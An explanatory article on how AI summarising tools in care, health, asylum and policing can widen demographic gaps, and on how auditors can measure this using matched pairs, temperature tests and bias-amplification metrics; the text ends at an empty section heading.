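# How AI Summaries and Reports Amplify Demographic Bias, and How to Test for It

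## What it means for a summary or report to amplify bias

Councils, hospitals, police forces and employers now use language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to summarize case files and write up conversations. Officials, doctors and recruiters then work from these texts. A model amplifies demographic bias when differences between groups, such as women and men or speakers of two dialects, are larger in its text than in the source material.

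Suppose a social worker visits an 84-year-old man and writes, "Mr Hughes has fallen twice since March. He needs help with washing and can't manage the stairs. His daughter comes on Sundays. He says he is coping." Someone copies the note, changes "Mr" to "Mrs" and the pronouns to match, and puts both versions through the same summarising tool. The first summary reads, "Mr Hughes has had two falls, cannot manage stairs and needs help with personal care." The second reads, "Mrs Hughes says she is coping at home with some mobility problems and has support from her daughter." Neither summary is false, but a manager who used them to allocate care hours would probably give Mr Hughes more.

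Part of the trouble is a selection difference, meaning that the summaries include different facts: the falls have gone from hers. Part of it is a wording difference, the same fact in different language, as when "cannot manage stairs" becomes "some mobility problems". A summary can also contain unsupported content, a statement that the note gives no grounds for, and it may do so more often for one group than another. (One pair like this would prove little even if it were real. Many of these tools give a somewhat different summary each time they run on the same note.)

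### How a language model writes a summary

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its input is an instruction, such as "summarise this note in one sentence for a care manager", and the source text, which may be notes, a transcript, an application or comments. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the input, and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of human writing, and usually from further training on answers that people have rated.

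A summary leaves out many of the facts in its source, normally without listing which ones. The facts that remain are those the model's probabilities favoured, given the instruction. The model also generates some of the wording itself, because it doesn't have to copy phrases from the note. The word "Mrs" in the note can affect both which facts are kept and how they are worded. If the model's training text describes old women and old men in different terms, "Mrs" may make one set of terms more likely. Whether this happens in a particular tool, and by how much, has to be tested.

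### Inherited bias, amplification and the label effect

Suppose we count mentions of physical care needs and find them in 80% of social workers' notes about men and 76% of their notes about women, but in 70% and 58% of the summaries, respectively. The input gap is the difference between the groups in the source texts, 4 percentage points. The output gap is the difference in the summaries, 12 points. Inherited bias is the part of the output gap that was already in the source texts, here 4 points, and amplification is the growth from 4 to 12. Measuring that growth as a ratio instead of by subtraction can give a different answer. The term "inherited bias" may be unfair to the social workers, since the men they visited may have had more physical needs.

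An identity cue is anything in the input that signals a person's group, such as a name, title, pronoun, stated race or dialect. The label effect is the change in output caused by changing only that cue, as in the example of Mr and Mrs Hughes.

When people say that AI "magnifies small differences", they may mean that a tool widens an existing gap between groups, or that a trivial cue changes a lot of the text it writes. Either can happen without the other. Suppose social workers tend to record women's physical needs near the end of a long note, after the family matters, and the tool gives more weight to whatever comes first. Its summaries will then omit more of the women's needs than the men's, which widens the gap, even though changing every "Mrs" to "Mr" would alter nothing. An auditor who only swaps titles will miss this problem. Now suppose instead that the tool writes more about physical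 needs when a note says "Mrs", and that this closes a gap that was in the notes. The tool has not amplified the gap, but it produces different summaries from notes that are identical except for the title. An auditor who only compares gaps on real files will miss that difference.

Machine-learning papers also use "bias amplification" to describe a model whose outputs are more skewed than its training data. Those results do not carry over directly to a summary of a particular note, because they compare outputs with the training data rather than with the source text.

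### Counterfactual fairness and the matched pair

Swapping the title and keeping the rest is a simple form of an idea that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) set out in *Counterfactual Fairness*. They call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a)=P(\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow a'}(U)=y \mid X=x, A=a)$$

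for every outcome $y$ and every other group $a'$. Here $A$ is the person's group, $X$ is what else one can observe about them, $U$ stands for background factors that do not depend on the group, and $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction. The arrow means that one sets $A$ to a given value in a causal model and lets the consequences follow.

The last step matters, as the paper's example of a car insurer shows. In it, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges that group, even if it deletes race from its data. If one of these drivers had been of another race, they might well have owned a car of another colour and paid less, so the price fails the test.

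A matched pair is two inputs that are the same except for the identity cue. It is a narrower test than the full counterfactual, which includes everything else that would have been different. If Mrs Hughes had been a man, for example, the social worker might have asked other questions and written another note. Researchers leave those differences out of a matched pair on purpose because they are testing the tool. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics built such pairs from real adult care records by swapping the gender in each one.

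A tool can pass a matched-pair test and still be part of an unfair process, because groups can fare differently elsewhere in the pipeline. The pipeline runs from the recording or record, through transcription, retrieval and generation, to the edited text and the decision.

### Differences that ought to be there

Summaries should sometimes differ between demographic groups. The World Health Organization defines anaemia as haemoglobin below 130 grams per litre of blood for men and below 120 for women who are not pregnant. If two clinical notes differ only in the patient's sex and both give a reading of 125, a good summary flags the reading for the man but not for the woman, and identical summaries would be wrong for one of them.

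No such reason justifies the differences between the summaries of Mr and Mrs Hughes. Sex has no bearing on whether a person who cannot climb stairs needs help, and older women break their hips more often than older men, so there was if anything more reason to keep the falls in her summary. Many cases fall between these two and need a clinician's judgement. An auditor does better to agree with the clinician on which differences sex would justify before seeing the results, because afterwards someone can find a medical reason for nearly anything.

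### Where the tools are in use, and what is public about their testing

In medicine, the common form is the ambient scribe, which records a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. English councils use similar products, such as Magic Notes, in adult social care. *Emerging Insights Series*, webinars from CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, covers tools that take notes, transcribe meetings and summarise actions in children's services.

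Some police departments in the United States let officers draft reports from body-camera audio with products such as Axon's Draft One. A Northumbria University project has mapped dozens of police AI tools in England and Wales. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, reports that 40% of them use generative AI for at least one task, such as summarising documents. Taka, who discussed the mapping with Statewatch, warned that such a tool could accidentally add content to a witness statement and make a weak case look stronger. The government plans for every force to review and summarise evidence with AI by 2027. The university recommends independent national evaluation of police AI beyond facial recognition.

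The best count of published testing comes from *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation. It found 45 AI tools in or next to the UK justice system, at least 28 of them built on large language models. Seven had a public evaluation, 37 had none, and one evaluation was under way. Of the 27 tools already live, 22 had no public evaluation. Government bodies ran three of the seven evaluations, all on government tools, academics ran another three, and a vendor commissioned the last. Sargeant notes that organisations may have tested more internally, but she found no UK study that reports how well a tool performs for different demographic groups.

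As an example of what such a study can find, Sargeant cites Mistica and colleagues, who tested an Australian tool that sorts requests for free legal help by area of law. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tool scored 0.671 overall and 0.540 for older people. In family law, it scored 0.793 overall and 0.545 for older people. These results don't measure bias in summaries, because sorting requests is a different task from summarising them, but they show that a tool can perform much worse for one group than its overall score suggests.

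#### Asylum interviews

Since April 2026, all asylum caseworkers at the Home Office, the British interior ministry, have had a tool that summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers the tool's pilot, in which caseworkers logged 334 cases with the summariser and 95 without it. Those who had it got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and a sample of their decisions did about as well in quality review as the comparison group's.

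The evaluation reports no significant difference in outcomes between the two groups of cases for the most common nationality, but notes that the numbers were too small to test all characteristics fully. The sample was small for that nationality too. Even if all 429 cases had belonged to it and about half the claims had succeeded, the two success rates would have needed to differ by roughly 11 percentage points to reach statistical significance. Specialists had also read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot provides little evidence about how a faulty summary affects a decision.

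That filter was not kept in the rollout. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, draws on ministers' letters and replies to freedom of information requests. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, which cites the full report, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 22% failed. Of 56 summaries that went to a second review, 30 failed it. The group estimates that the specialists checked 0.3% of all summaries, but it bases this figure on an estimate of 70,000 cases, not a count of summaries.

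The increase from the pilot's 9% to 22% may not mean the tool got worse, because the two checks may have used different standards. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a September reply from the Home Office explaining the current standard: a summary fails if specialists judge it useless for getting oriented in the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not fail a summary. Summaries that pass could therefore still differ between groups in which facts they include. There is no public breakdown of failures by nationality, language or sex.

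The Home Office completed equality assessments before the pilots, according to *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a written answer to Parliament on 13 April by the minister then responsible. Officials intended to publish an updated assessment once both this tool and a companion that searches country policy were in operation. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) reports that they had published none by June. The Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) found no adequate assessment of how far the tools discriminate.

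The government's main response is that a person decides every claim. In a second written answer, on 28 April, Norris said that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding. Alsherif and Deen object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against the transcript. Both statements can be true, and reading the summary first may influence how a caseworker interprets the transcript. The claimant would be best placed to notice an omission, but the Open Rights Group found that claimants do not learn that the tool was used.

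#### Barring referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service keeps the lists of people who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. It has entered its summariser in the government's register of algorithms, unlike the Home Office with its asylum tools. Illingworth (2026) quotes the entry at length in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*. The tool extracts key information, with citations, from the evidence in each referral. It serves a team of about 16 caseworkers, who receive some 1,200 cases a month and still make every decision. The Service tried it on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases, then on roughly 140 real ones. Illingworth found no published accuracy figure.

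The Service lists omissions and undue reliance on the summaries among the risks, and it requires caseworkers to review the source material. Its automated checks guard against unsupported content by testing whether each statement follows from the passages that the software retrieved. But as Illingworth points out, the checks can't flag a page that the software never retrieved. So if the tool dropped more of the favourable evidence about one group of people than about another, every summary could still pass.

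## Where small differences grow inside a summarising tool

A fact from a conversation or a case file passes through several stages before a decision-maker reads it, and it can drop out at any of them. Suppose each of four stages keeps a certain fact 95% of the time for men and 92% for women. If the stages are independent, the fact reaches the final text for 81% of men and 72% of women. The difference grows from 3 percentage points to about 10, although no single stage looks very unfair.

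Researchers know more about some stages than others. They have measured transcription errors and omissions in clinical scribes, in a few cases comparing them by accent or language. The evidence on retrieval comes from search and question-answering systems. The effects of length limits and word choice follow from arithmetic, but researchers can only infer how large they are in working summarisers. An auditor should first find out which stages a tool has, since one that summarises short typed notes needs neither transcription nor retrieval.

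### Transcription

Scribes and police report tools start with audio. Speech recognition software converts it into text by estimating which words best fit the sound and the words around them. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER}=100\times\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$ is the number of words that the software replaced with others, $D$ the number it dropped, $I$ the number it inserted, and $N$ the number of words the person said.

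In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognition systems on interviews with Americans and found average word error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reports that the team therefore attributed the gap mainly to how the systems handled sound.

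Newer systems make fewer errors for everyone, but most still make more for Black speakers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues ran nine models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate on all nine. The most accurate model got 8.5% of their words wrong, compared with 2.8% for White speakers. This gap is smaller in percentage points than in 2020 but larger as a ratio, though the comparison is rough because reading aloud is easier to transcribe than an interview. On Whisper-large-v3, a widely used OpenAI model, the rates were 10.2% and 9.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The five models with a built-in large language model had no wider racial gaps than the Whisper models, although a language model might be expected to push dialect towards standard written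 English.

The racial gap in speech recognition errors varies by product. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) gives average error rates of 20% for African American speakers and 15% for White speakers across four commercial systems. Google's rates were 26% and 16%, while IBM's system made errors on 21% of words for both groups. But IBM's rate for Chicanx (Mexican American) speakers was 35%, so equal error rates for two groups don't mean that a third group's rate will be similar.

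Waiting for better models may not help much. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, mostly of people who speak English as a second language. For each set, they measured the gap between the standard accent and the accent that the systems handled worst. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, which compares southern British and Irish English, the newest system's gap was back to the average for the whole period, about 9 points.

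Mojarad and Tang looked for the features of speech that cause the errors, using some 10,000 utterances by 223 African American speakers. Speakers of African American English can leave out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", and can pronounce words with shortened endings, such as "tes'" for "test". Leaving out the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while shortening an ending mainly affected that word. Larger models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

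The error rate counts a missing "um" and a missing "not" equally, although losing "not" can reverse the meaning of a symptom in the summary. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested four systems on conversations between nurses and patients at home. All four were less accurate for Black patients than for White patients, and the transcripts differed significantly between the two groups in how well they preserved emotional and social words. A summary of how someone is coping depends on such words. But the transcripts came from only five Black and five White patients.

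Transcription software can also insert words that nobody said. On Indian-accented speech, insertions made up half of Whisper-large-v3's errors in the tests by Ginjala and colleagues. Some were repeated phrases, but others were fluent and wrong, as when "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A summariser that receives only the transcript can't detect this. When the team added silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the ratio between a smaller Whisper model's error rates for the worst-served and best-served accents rose from about 3 to 15.

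Even a transcript with every word right can mislead if the software assigns words to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how scribes work, gives the example of a clinician's question recorded as the patient's statement. "Any trouble remembering your tablets?" could then be summarised as a memory problem.

### How many transcription errors reach the note

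*Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested five scribes on recordings of 14 simulated medical visits. The four that produced full transcripts made an average of 13.9 substantive transcription errors per visit, and 19.5% of these, or roughly 2.7 per visit, reached the note. The language model may correct some of the others from context, and it leaves much of the conversation out of the note. If the same share of errors reached the notes for every group of speakers, a group with twice as many transcription errors would have twice as many of them in its notes. The study did not compare groups, so it is unknown whether the share is the same.

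*Evaluating AI Scribes in Mental Health* (Tahir and Seneviratne, 2026) compared finished summaries by accent and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Nine people with various British and international accents read identical psychiatric scripts to three tools approved for use in the National Health Service. One tool's accuracy ranged from 82% for a southern English accent to 69% for a Nigerian one. Another scored 19% for the southern English accent because its speech recognition failed. With nine speakers, one failed recording can affect the results more than any accent, and the study could easily have missed a moderate gap.

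A study of family doctors, *Ambient scribe in general practice*, likewise found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but it did find poorer summaries for patients who switched languages during the consultation. That result fits the criticism in *Beyond Time Saved* that most published evaluations cover English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, and so leave out the conditions in which scribes are most likely to perform poorly.

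Interpreted consultations are one such condition. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted 20 interpreter mistakes into conversations between a Spanish-speaking patient and an English-speaking clinician. Both languages were audible on the recordings, so a scribe could in principle have used the original words. Two scribes carried 11 and 12 of the mistakes into their notes. These included 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in interpreting the clinician. In these conversations, the patient's own account was the part most exposed to error. Rabotin and colleagues saw only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the software had failed to transcribe the Spanish or had transcribed it but used the English instead.

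An auditor can separate those two explanations by keeping the transcripts. If several people read the same script aloud and the transcripts differ in substance, the problem is in speech recognition. If the transcripts match but the notes differ, the problem is in a later step.

### Retrieval

When a file is too long to give to the model in full, software first searches it for relevant passages and passes on only those. It usually uses an embedding model, which converts each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. The software scores every passage by how close its numbers are to those of the query and keeps the top few. If it keeps ten, the passage ranked eleventh cannot appear in the summary.

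Dutta (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models*, tested whether the mention of race affects this ranking. He used a language model to write 50 short crime and witness reports and made five versions of each, in which the person was White, Black, Asian, Hispanic or of no stated race. He then ran 20 queries, such as "Who assaulted someone?", through six embedding models. The largest difference in similarity was 0.068 on a standard scale where statisticians call anything below 0.2 negligible. In the crime reports, the versions with "Black", "Asian" or "Hispanic" scored slightly but significantly lower than those with no race, while "White" made no significant difference. Yet adding a race moved a report by an average of 1.8 to 7.4 ranks, depending on the model.

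The experiment inflates those rank differences because all five versions of every report competed in the same list, whereas a real archive would normally hold one version of each. If a model placed the five versions next to each other in random order, any two would be two ranks apart on average, which is more than the best model's 1.8. A report could also drop five places instead of one by falling behind a single other incident, so a drop of seven places might mean falling behind only one or two.

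OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 had the smallest similarity gap but the largest movement in rank, probably because it gives many reports almost the same score, so a slight change moves a report past many others. An auditor therefore learns little from similarity scores alone. A better test is to change the identity cue in one document at a time, leaving the rest of the archive unchanged, and count how often that document drops out of the passages that the summarising model receives.

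Dutta studied searches for suspects, so it is an inference that the same thing happens in a summariser such as the Disclosure and Barring Service's, which also works from retrieved passages. The effect may be weaker within one person's file, because changing "Mr" to "Mrs" alters many of the competing passages at once and could shift their scores together.

Retrieval can also enlarge errors from transcription. Bao (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, had synthetic voices with four accents ask questions that required facts from several documents, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. On one set of questions, the simplest retrieval system scored 0.617 on typed questions and 0.513 on transcripts of the Nigerian-accented voice. The most complex system fell from 0.730 to 0.588, a drop 36% larger than the simplest system's. On the other two sets,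 its drop was 42% and 67% larger. Complex systems search repeatedly or follow links between names, so a misheard name can cause errors at more than one step. Misheard names featured in more than half of the failures on every set.

The complex system still gave better answers to the Nigerian-accented voice than the simple one did. An organisation that upgraded would thus improve the service for everyone and widen the gap at the same time. (Bao says that the study is not a fairness audit, and synthetic voices are a poor guide to how real speakers would fare.)

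### Selection under a length limit

A word limit creates another cut-off. The effect is easier to see if we imagine that the model ranks facts by score, although language models do not keep an explicit ranking. Suppose a longer version of the note about Mr and Mrs Hughes contains many facts, and the summary has room for five. Four of them score far above the others whichever title the note uses. "Has fallen twice" scores 0.61 for Mr Hughes and 0.59 for Mrs Hughes, while "daughter visits on Sundays" scores 0.60 for both. The falls therefore rank fifth for him and sixth for her, so only his summary mentions them.

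Her summary mentions the daughter's visits instead. A difference of 0.02 has removed a risk and added a source of support, and both changes make her seem to need less help. Both summaries would include the risk and the visits if the limit were six facts, and would leave out both facts if it were four.

A difference that appears and disappears as the word limit changes is a sign of this mechanism, so running each matched pair at several lengths can help detect it. If a tool also writes shorter summaries for one group, it cuts that group's facts sooner, which would matter for care records. A tool can drop a minority view in the same way when it condenses many people's comments.

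AI scribes often leave out information. About three quarters of the errors that Anderson and colleagues found in notes were omissions. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, reviewers found 127 errors in 44 draft notes, and 88 of them were omissions. In Tahir and Seneviratne's study, missing or incomplete content accounted for more than 92% of each tool's errors. These studies do not show that a length limit caused the omissions.

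### The choice of the likeliest word

Small differences can also grow when a model picks a single word. Suppose a model describing someone's condition has only two possible next words, "disabled" and "frail". The probability of "disabled" is 0.52 if the note is about a man and 0.48 if it is about a woman. If the software always takes the likelier word, it writes "disabled" for every man and "frail" for every woman, so a difference of 4 percentage points in the probabilities becomes a difference of 100 in the text.

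If the probabilities are instead 0.30 and 0.26, "frail" is the more likely word in both cases, so the software writes "frail" for everyone and the difference disappears. The same rule can amplify a gap or erase it, depending on how close the two words' probabilities are.

Most software does not always take the likeliest word. It draws at random according to the probabilities, after adjusting them with a setting called temperature:

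$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's original probability for word $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $p_i'$ is the adjusted probability. At a temperature of 1 nothing changes. Lower temperatures favour the likelier words, and as $T$ approaches 0 the software takes the likeliest word every time. In the example, this is how often it would write "disabled":

| Temperature | Men, from 0.52 | Women, from 0.48 | Gap in points | Men, from 0.30 | Women, from 0.26 | Gap in points |
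|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 4 | 30% | 26% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% | 8 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.9 |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Raising the temperature above 1 narrows the gap in the first case, to about 2 points at a temperature of 2, but it also makes unlikely words more common, including wrong ones. A low temperature does not produce a gap of 100 points across a whole caseload, because the probabilities vary from note to note and the chosen word will change only in notes where the words are nearly tied.

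One changed word can affect the rest of the summary, because the model chooses each word based on those it has already written. After "disabled" it may write about equipment and care needs, and after "frail" about age and family. An auditor who can change the temperature should run the same matched pairs at several settings. If the two groups always get different words at temperature 0 but a similar mix at 1, this suggests the words were nearly tied. If the difference stays large at 1, the model's probabilities for the two groups are far apart. Vendors often fix the temperature, in which case the auditor should at least ask what it is.

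### Why training can exaggerate a pattern

The model's probabilities may themselves exaggerate patterns in its training text. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in image classifiers in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They trained the classifiers to sort pictures into two classes, and inverted some of the pictures to create an artificial group that was easy to recognise. They varied how often inverted pictures belonged to each class. When group and class were partly related, the classifiers consistently made the relation stronger than it had been in the training data.

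Guessing can produce the same result. If 60% of the ordinary pictures belong to class A, and a classifier cannot tell what a picture shows, its best guess for an ordinary picture is always A. It will be right 60% of the time, but it will put 100% of the ordinary pictures in class A.

Hall and colleagues suggest that small classifiers amplified bias because they relied on the easy cue when the picture was hard to interpret. Very large classifiers also amplified it, perhaps because they had spare capacity to learn the cue and used it to make more confident predictions. Medium-sized ones amplified it least. The effect also depended on whether the class or the group was easier to recognise. When the class was easier, classifiers early in training weakened the bias instead.

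"Mrs" is easy for a language model to pick up, while the evidence of how much help someone needs may be spread over several pages. The model might therefore rely on the title more than it should, particularly where the notes are vague. This is an inference from much smaller models used for a different task, but an auditor can check it by comparing how much the title affects summaries of clear notes and summaries of vague ones.

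### Filling gaps with unsupported content

Clinical notes and reference letters have standard parts, and a model may fill one in even when the source text contains nothing for it. The content it adds then depends on what such documents usually say about similar people.

Small differences can grow easily in reference letters because the user often provides only a few details and the model must fill in the rest. In 2023 Wan and colleagues studied letters written by ChatGPT and by Alpaca, an early open model. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) recounts that the letters more often described women as kind or great to work with, and men as experts or standouts. A summariser has a full source text, so it should have less to invent, and newer models may behave differently.

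Scribes do invent things, though much less often than they leave things out. In Tahir and Seneviratne's tests, statements with no basis in the script accounted for between 1% and 2.3% of each tool's errors. Anderson and colleagues found invented test results and invented comments on a patient's memory or on whether the patient took medication as prescribed. In the study by Rabotin and colleagues, a patient said that he did not hear well, but the interpreter left this out. The scribe's note then recorded "no other hearing problems", as if the patient had denied the symptom. These findings do not show that scribes invent more for one group than for another.

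In police work, an invented detail might strengthen a weak case. Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, point out that it might also ruin a strong case if the defence finds the addition and uses it to discredit the witness.

One safeguard is to make the tool leave visible gaps. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Axon, describes a system whose language model writes "INSERT" wherever it needs information that the transcript lacks. The officer must edit every gap before going on, and then sign the report. This gives the model an alternative to making something up, but it can only help where the model detects that something is missing. A misheard sentence looks complete, so the model leaves no gap for the officer to fill.

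To find unsupported content, an auditor has to check each statement in the output against the source text and count, for each group, those with no basis there. The subjects of these statements matter as well as their number, because two groups could have equally many invented statements, with harmless ones about the weather for one group and doubts about honesty for the other.

### Evaluative sentences

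Summaries often end with an overall judgement, such as "Mrs Hughes is managing well with family support". The note gives the number of times she has fallen, but a reader could defend more than one of "managing well", "managing" and "struggling". Near ties between words are probably more common in such judgements than in factual sentences, so an identity cue is more likely to change the wording. Summaries of résumés have the same weakness when they include an opinion of the candidate.

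The nearest evidence comes from feedback on school essays, which is mostly evaluation rather than summary. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) asked six models for feedback on 600 real essays that contained gendered words. They swapped the words, for instance "he" for "she", and measured how much the meaning of the feedback changed. They also ran some unchanged essays again to see how much the feedback varied anyway. In all six models, changing male words to female ones altered the feedback more than the reverse. When they left the essay unchanged and stated the author's gender in the instructions, only the GPT and Llama models reacted. Feedback tended to support the student's autonomy when the cues were male and to be more controlling when they were female.

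A larger movement does not mean worse feedback. The two directions also used different essays, 300 for each, so part of the asymmetry may come from the essays. An auditor can still use the method by separating evaluative sentences from factual ones and comparing matched pairs on each kind. If the factual sentences agree and the judgements differ, removing the judgements may be the simplest fix.

The person who edits the draft can add judgements too. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of scribe drafts with the versions that clinicians finalised. They searched both for a list of stigmatising terms, meaning words that doubt, blame or demean the patient, and found them in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Of all sections, 6.1% had no such terms until editing added them, and 3.6% had terms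 that editing removed entirely.

Those percentages probably overstate the problem, because the list of 251 terms includes "control" and "failure", which often refer to blood sugar or the heart. The word clinicians added most often was "states", which can be neutral or hint at disbelief. Zhou and colleagues did not break the results down by patient group, so the study does not show whether editing widens a gap between groups. An auditor who examines only the finished notes may blame the tool for words a clinician added, so auditors should ask for the drafts as well.

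## Choosing a baseline: inherited, amplified and added bias

Whether a summarising tool amplifies bias depends on the baseline, the figure an auditor compares its output with. Suppose a tool describes 30% of women and 20% of men as frail, a gap of 10 percentage points. The social workers' notes it summarised had a gap of 7 points, so the tool widened it by 3. But when experienced staff summarised the same notes by hand, the gap was 12 points, so the tool does better than the people it would replace. Doctors who examined everyone might find a true difference of 8 points, which the tool would overstate by 2.

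The training data is a fourth possible baseline, and developers use it to find out whether a model exaggerates the patterns it learned. Comparing a summary with its source text shows what the tool did to a particular set of notes. An organisation can compare the tool's summaries with human-written ones of the same notes to find out whether switching to the tool would increase bias. The real population is the right baseline for checking whether decision-makers get accurate information, but the true figures are often unknown.

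The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, had a language model fill in missing pronouns for people in various occupations, and scored the same answers against several baselines, where a positive score means amplification. The model scored 0.137 against an assumption that "he" and "she" should be equally common in every occupation, 0.037 against English Wikipedia, which was part of its training data, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. The model still used "he" too often overall, which exaggerated the male majority in some occupations and reduced the female majority in others. The average partly concealed this, so the negative score doesn't mean that the model was fair.

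### Measures that use the training data

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the measure that most later work builds on. They studied software that looks at a photograph and predicts both the activity in it and the gender of the person doing it. Their bias score is the share of an activity's images that show a given group:

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'}c(o,g')}$$

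Here $c(o,g)$ is the number of images that show activity $o$ and group $g$. For cooking and women, the score was about 0.66 in the training images and 0.84 in the model's predictions for new images. Men went from a third of the cooks to 16%. (The paper's abstract gives these results as 33% and 68%, which are the gaps between women and men in percentage points.)

To get one figure for the whole model, Zhao and colleagues took the activities in which a group had more than an equal share of the training images, and averaged the change in its score:

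$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{g}\;\sum_{o:\,b^*(o,g)>1/|G|}\left(\tilde b(o,g)-b^*(o,g)\right)$$

In this formula, $b^*$ is the score in the training data, $\tilde b$ is the score in the predictions, $|O|$ is the number of activities and $|G|$ is the number of groups. The average increase over 212 activities was 0.050, or 5 percentage points. It was 0.072 for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the training images. Only 46% of the activities became more skewed, so the average must reflect large increases in some of them.

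Wang and Russakovsky found several faults in this measure, including that it ignores how many people of each group are in the data. In a second set of photographs that Zhao and colleagues used, men made up about 71% of the people, but only 56% of the images with an oven showed a man. Ovens were therefore associated with women, but the measure treats them as associated with men because it uses only the 56%. The model strengthened the association with women by predicting even fewer men with ovens, and the measure counted this as a reduction in bias.

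The measure also combines errors in labelling gender with errors in detecting objects. Men's share of the images with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions because the model too often labelled people near keyboards as men. Detecting keyboards too often in images of men could also have raised the share, but the model detected them too rarely in those images. The part to fix was therefore the gender recognition.

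A third fault is that the measure counts only associations in which a group has more than its equal share, which can hide amplification when there are three or more groups. Wang and Russakovsky's replacement is

$$\text{BiasAmp}_{\rightarrow}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A||\mathcal T|}\sum_{a,t}\Big[y_{at}\Delta_{at}+(1-y_{at})(-\Delta_{at})\Big]$$

where $a$ is a group, $t$ is a label such as "keyboard", and $|\mathcal A|$ and $|\mathcal T|$ are the numbers of groups and labels. The term $y_{at}$ is 1 if the two occur together more often than chance in the training data, that is, if $P(a,t)>P(a)P(t)$, and 0 otherwise. This allows for the size of each group. When the two occur together less often than chance, the minus sign makes a further decrease count as amplification. To measure how far the group affects the label, one sets

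$$\Delta_{at}=P(\hat T_t=1\mid A_a=1)-P(T_t=1\mid A_a=1)$$

where the hat marks a prediction. To measure the opposite direction, one uses $P(\hat A_a=1\mid T_t=1)-P(A_a=1\mid T_t=1)$ instead. An auditor of summaries mostly needs the first version, because the worry is that a person's gender changes what the summary says, and few summarisers have to guess anyone's gender.

Much of the amplification in the second set of photographs came from a single setting, the cut-off at which the model labels someone a man. The model labelled 75.6% of the people as men when the true share was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the cut-off so that the two shares matched, amplification by the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction that Zhao and colleagues had designed reduced it only to 0.021.

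An average like this can hide changes that cancel out. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) trained a model in which one feature's bias score rose by 0.61 and another's fell by 0.60, so the 2017 measure was about zero. They recommend averaging the sizes of the changes and ignoring their signs. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) object that this makes a model that reduces bias look the same as one that increases it. Both criticisms are right, and an auditor testing one tool can avoid both problems by reporting each feature separately. A single score is more useful for ranking many models.

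### Amplification that shrank under a fairer comparison

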